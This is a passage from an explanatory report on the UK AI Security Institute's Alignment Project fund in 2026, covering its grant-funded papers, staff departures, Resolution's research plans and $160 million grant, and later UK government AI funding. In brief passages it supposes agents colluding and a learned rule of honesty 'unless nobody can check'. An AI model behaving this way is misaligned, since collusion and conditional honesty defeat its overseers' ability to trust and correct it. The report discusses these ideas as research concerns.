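The theory uses the same mathematics for both of the agenda's questions. It treats a prohibited action as one with a reward of minus infinity, so restricting an agent is an extreme case of changing its incentives. One example compares two ways to improve training. The first reduces the average bias of the models it produces, and the second reduces the developer's uncertainty about that bias, which the paper calls interpretability. Progress on one is worth more when the other is good. For a fund that pays for both, this is a modest argument against concentrating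 on either.

The paper is a preliminary draft with deliberately simple examples and no experiments with real models. Most of its results show only that good behaviour is one stable outcome, not that it is the only one. Several agents might settle on a different outcome, such as colluding, and Bergemann and colleagues leave that problem for later work. None of their five main examples covers memory design or how a system adapts to its user over time, the two topics the UK AI Security Institute had announced for the project, so more papers may follow.

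### Which results belong to the fund

The Alignment Project is the only funder the economists name, so the link to the grant is clear, although their universities presumably paid part of the cost through salaries. The paper builds on earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Koh and a co-author that supplied ideas for one of the examples, so the grant may have paid to develop existing ideas. Koh lists affiliations with both Columbia University and Google DeepMind, so the research is not strictly independent of the frontier labs.

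The midtraining researchers had grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, and did not say what each paid for. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Alignment Project's grant changed the size or timing of the experiments. Most of the work was probably done after the award, since it responds to studies published from March 2026 onwards. The same six people had also published a forum post in June, *Your model organisms might be fried*, which the Alignment Project's grant may have supported.

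Neither paper names OpenAI or Microsoft as a funder. The coalition has not published which backer paid for which project, so nobody can trace a published result to either company's money.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) thanks ARIA, CIFAR and Coefficient Giving for support, and OpenAI for access to its models. ARIA, CIFAR and OpenAI all back the Alignment Project, but the acknowledgements do not name the fund, so there is no good reason to count the paper among its results. A paper that the fund did support could also be missed, because backers could issue their own contracts and a grantee might thank only ARIA for money awarded through the fund.

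The paper would have suited the fund's agenda well. Earlier theorists mostly asked what happens when debaters already know how the judge will decide. Lechner and colleagues ask how debaters could learn this from a series of verdicts. In one of their examples, debaters who compete can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. In another, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge is always right. If the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts on average, they can make at least 150 mistakes, even when the wrong verdicts are picked at random in advance.

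That is a problem for the debate safety case, which relied on human judges' random errors cancelling out over many debates. The examples are artificial and describe the worst case, so real training may go better. But they suggest that the judges' quality deserves as much study as the rules of the debate. Neither paper that credits the fund addresses this directly, though debate is prominent in AISI's agenda.

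The count of two papers is a minimum, because the UK AI Security Institute listed no publications on the fund's home page in August and researchers do not all refer to the fund in the same way. Some may credit the department that signed their contract, or give only a grant number. Counting everything grantees published would not be reliable either, because some of their papers came out before the awards. Silverstein's paper on symmetry breaking, for example, appeared in January.

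It is too soon to judge most of the projects. A team that started in March on the fund's default one-year term would not finish until early 2027. The ELLIS Institute's two-year project on test awareness is unlikely to end before 2028.

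## May to December 2026: the second round, staff departures and other funding

When the UK government announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer, but none is on record. By 13 August the fund was closed to applications, and the UK AI Security Institute had written on its website, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute expected to run other academic grant schemes and said the coalition might consider grants above £1 million in future, so it doesn't seem to have given up on the fund altogether.

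AISI told researchers to watch its general grants page for news. On 31 May that page listed only the Challenge Fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000, and the closed Systemic Safety Grants. But the page also still advertised a webinar from June 2025, so it is a poor guide to AISI's plans at the time.

The change was probably hardest on the 41 teams that reached the shortlist but won no funding. They already had full proposals and could have resubmitted them with little extra work. Some of those proposals will quickly become outdated, especially any that involve experiments on that year's models.

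### Whether the money had run out

The fund may have had no money left, but the official accounts differ. In February the government called the £27 million "now available", but by August AISI counted it as already awarded in the first round.

Both statements most likely describe the same spending because, judging by Irving's appeal in November 2025, even the first round needed slightly more than the fund ever raised. A second round would then have depended on new pledges from the start. No new backer had publicly joined by August, when the coalition had the same 16 members as after the February announcement.

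AISI could instead have held some money back in February and spent it on the first round later. Extra projects can't have used much of it. At the average of £450,000, a reserve of £5 million would have paid for 11 more, bringing the total to 71, which AISI would presumably have described as "over 70". Extensions could have used more. The four Canadian projects, for example, had an optional second year.

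Resolution, a non-profit that former members of AISI's alignment team helped to found, gave a third figure when it wrote that the team had run "the £30m Alignment Project". This may be the fund's total rounded up or include compute credits.

Even if the fund had run out, that would not fully explain the decision, because the government could have added money to it. In October the government allocated another £120 million to AISI.

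### Departures from AISI's alignment team

In May 2026, Irving announced that he was leaving AISI to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He planned to start a non-profit for alignment research there and to stay on as an adviser to AISI. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the institute his favourite job to date and said he had mixed feelings about leaving. By May he was spending only about a fifth of his time on alignment and the rest advising most of AISI's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk.

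Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team also left to co-found the new organisation, which launched in June as Sequent and was later renamed Resolution. Pfau had co-written the safety case sketch based on debate. Resolution said that more researchers from the alignment team would join. The other founders, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Murfet, its head of research, had given up a tenured post to work on alignment.

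The departures and the change of plan for the second round became public within about three months of each other. The two may be linked, because a smaller alignment team would have found it harder to assess another 800 applications, but neither AISI nor Irving connected them.

The departures could also affect projects that already have grants. If a project's Research Sponsor has left, someone else has to learn the work partway through. That would matter more for a two-year project such as the ELLIS Institute's than for one due to finish in the autumn.

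### What Resolution plans to do

Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants people to have good reasons to expect that it will behave well. Developers can observe a model in training and in tests they arrange, but they have to assume that it will behave similarly on long tasks in the outside world, where they can't easily control what happens. Resolution considers most of the AI labs' methods reactive, meaning that they may work but give no principled way to tell when they will fail.

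Resolution is looking for such reasons in two places, one of which is the asymptotic guarantees that AISI's alignment team had already favoured. It aims to prove these guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

The other is a better scientific understanding of how networks learn, and this is where Timaeus's speciality, singular learning theory, comes in. Many different settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour. The lowest parts of the loss landscape are therefore often flat surfaces with creases and crossings, rather than the bottom of a bowl. The theory assigns each such region a number, λ (lambda), which is smaller when more of the nearby settings work almost as well. An idealised learner, one that weighs up every possible setting by the rules of probability,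 will favour the region with the lowest value of roughly

n × L + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example in that region, and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a simple rule has a λ of 50, and a more complicated rule has a λ of 100 but a loss 0.01 lower. With 10,000 examples, the complicated rule gains 100 on the first term and loses about 460 on the second, so the learner settles on the simple rule. With 100,000 examples, it gains 1,000 and loses about 576, so the learner settles on the complicated rule. The switch happens at about 55,000 examples. If the simple rule is "be honest" and the complicated one is "be honest unless nobody can check", a developer would want to know when that point is near.

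Real networks learn by gradient descent and are not idealised learners, so the formula is at best an approximation. Developers also can't use it to identify which rule is the good one. Resolution accepts this, and says developers may be able to use singular learning theory to decide when to intervene in training, but would need scalable oversight to decide what behaviour to aim for.

Scalable oversight needs help from learning theory in turn, because, as Resolution writes, debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the safe equilibria.

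#### Many bets in one organisation

Resolution calls its research areas bets and says that all of them could fail. Ten independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, would still have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. The areas include mechanism design, the estimation of very low probabilities and LawZero's Scientist AI, and they overlap a good deal with what the Alignment Project pays for.

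Unlike the fund, Resolution puts its researchers in the same place. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get about six exchanges, while people in the same building can talk every day. But people who work together may also start to think alike, and then their approaches will tend to fail together. To counter this, Resolution uses a federated structure in which a handful of research directors choose their own direction, culture and staff, and report to Irving. Whether that is enough probably depends on whom Resolution hires, since Irving thinks the labs' safety teams have converged on too few strategies.

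#### Automated research

Resolution also wants AI agents to do much of the work. It thinks this recently became realistic, because coding agents improved rapidly from late 2025 and models have begun to settle open problems in mathematics. But it is hard to tell real progress from results that only look right. Resolution argues for combining theory with experiments because each can catch errors the other misses.

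Suppose agents produce 1,000 claimed results, of which 50 are sound, and a check passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the others. After one check, 95 of the 140 remaining results are unsound. After a second, equally good and independent check, about 10 of the remaining 50 are unsound. But a proof and an experiment are not always independent. If both use the same poor definition of honesty, for instance, both can pass a result that is worthless for alignment.

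An early product of this approach appeared in October. Resolution formalised a theorem called resolution of singularities, writing out the proof in a form that the program Lean can check. The theorem allows mathematicians to replace a surface that has creases and crossings with a smooth one, which is why singular learning theory needs it. One researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan, then had one agent direct other agents in carrying it out. Clark reported in *Import AI 478* (2026) that this took about a week, produced about 600,000 lines of Lean and cost an estimated $135,000 in AI use.

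That is about £100,000, slightly more than each of the Alignment Project's Canadian teams received for its first year. The theorem was already known, and proving it again does not make any AI system safer. But Resolution says it has already used the resulting library to extend parts of singular learning theory.

Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. Models make mistakes, which are hardest to catch in work that depends on judgement, such as deciding which theorem is worth proving.

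At a conference in August, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who said that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligent systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026). Even if Yudkowsky is right, Resolution could still be useful by showing clearly why alignment is hard, as it also proposes to do.

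### The $160 million grant

In July Resolution received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is unconditional. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution had hoped to raise $100–150 million at first, so the unconditional part alone reached that range. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

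At October's exchange rate, the whole grant is worth about £120 million, or 4.4 times the Alignment Project's total. The unconditional part, about £81 million, is three times that total, and the conditional part also exceeds it. OpenAI's $7.5 million pledge equals less than 5% of the whole grant. One philanthropic funder therefore gave a single new organisation far more than all 16 coalition members together had contributed for 60 projects.

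The two sums cover different expenses. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and it will pay well above academic rates and spend heavily on computing, whereas the Alignment Project paid people who mostly already had university posts. Resolution did not say what period its grant covers, so the annual amounts can't be compared.

Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the initial conversation, while the Alignment Project announced its awards more than 23 weeks after its application deadline. The comparison is slightly unfair to AISI, which had to assess more than 800 applications and then look for more money. Coefficient was considering one organisation, led by a scientist with a long record in the field. But if AISI wants to keep such people, or fund them after they leave, it now has to compete with a donor that can move this fast.

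#### What the grant means for other researchers

The unconditional part of the money includes a regranting budget, which Resolution plans to use partly to fund good alignment research elsewhere. Resolution described this budget as small and gave no figure, so academics who had been waiting for the Alignment Project's second round could not count on it as a replacement.

Resolution could also make recruitment harder for other groups. It admits that the field has few experienced researchers and that it will be recruiting from the same people. It doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. The sector therefore has more money for established researchers and, at least for a while, one fewer route in for the newcomers the Alignment Project was meant to attract.

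Coefficient is Resolution's only initial funder, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources later. It expects some of the new philanthropic money in AI safety to come through the OpenAI Foundation and from the wealth created by Anthropic's stock market flotation. Resolution decided against joining a lab partly because, if it finds only obstacles to alignment, "it is easier to be loud from the outside". Money originally from the labs would test that independence much as a company's grant does, though less directly if the donors are individuals. Even without such money, the labs would have some influence over Resolution, because it wants access to their most advanced models.

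### The October package

On 24 October 2026 the government set out new AI spending ahead of its Budget but published no total. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the total at around £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the separate items and got £621 million, of which only £415 million was for security. The rest included a chip-design academy and investments in British AI companies.

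| Security item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |

None of these items is specifically for alignment research. The closest is the £120 million for AISI, which is for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury's description of that item doesn't mention alignment or grants to outside researchers, but "research" could cover both. If AISI put a tenth of the money into outside alignment grants, that would be £12 million, as much as the Alignment Project gained from all its new pledges in February. A future round therefore looks affordable, but it will depend on AISI's priorities.

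In late November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This probably includes much of the October money, so adding the two totals would count some of it twice. The statement does not mention alignment grants either.

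#### OpenAI's contribution to biosecurity

OpenAI also supported the October package, promising £100 million in compute and model credits to the AI Biosecurity Lab, a new non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats and help develop vaccines and treatments. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government did not name Microsoft among the partners.

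At face value, OpenAI's biosecurity promise is about 18 times its pledge to the Alignment Project. The real difference is smaller, because the promise is in credits, while OpenAI announced the February pledge as a grant of money. Unlike a theorem about debate, biosecurity also gives a company a use for its models that it can show the public. The lab's work may well be valuable, but it addresses what people might do with biology and AI, and would not make a model more likely to act as its developers intend.

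Later in the year, OpenAI also supported outside alignment work on a much smaller scale, giving Lechner and colleagues model access for their November paper on debate.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. The government published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day, after Burnham had read two passages aloud to a committee of senior MPs.

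In the first passage, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain how far this would go. In the second, they warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and again stressed their uncertainty. Byrne (2026) also transcribed the second passage in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

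Neither passage mentions the Alignment Project or includes a request for alignment funding. The warning does strengthen the case for such funding, because a government that fears capabilities will outrun oversight can try to slow capabilities or speed up oversight. It also implies that slow research is less useful, since a one-year grant that follows a five-month selection process may produce its results after the models it concerns are out of date. This is close to Resolution's argument for automating the work.

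In response, Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: people should keep control of AI, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should verify how developers manage those risks, and AI should be a force for good. He offered other countries AISI's help in testing models, and said the UK would put AI at the top of the agenda when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.
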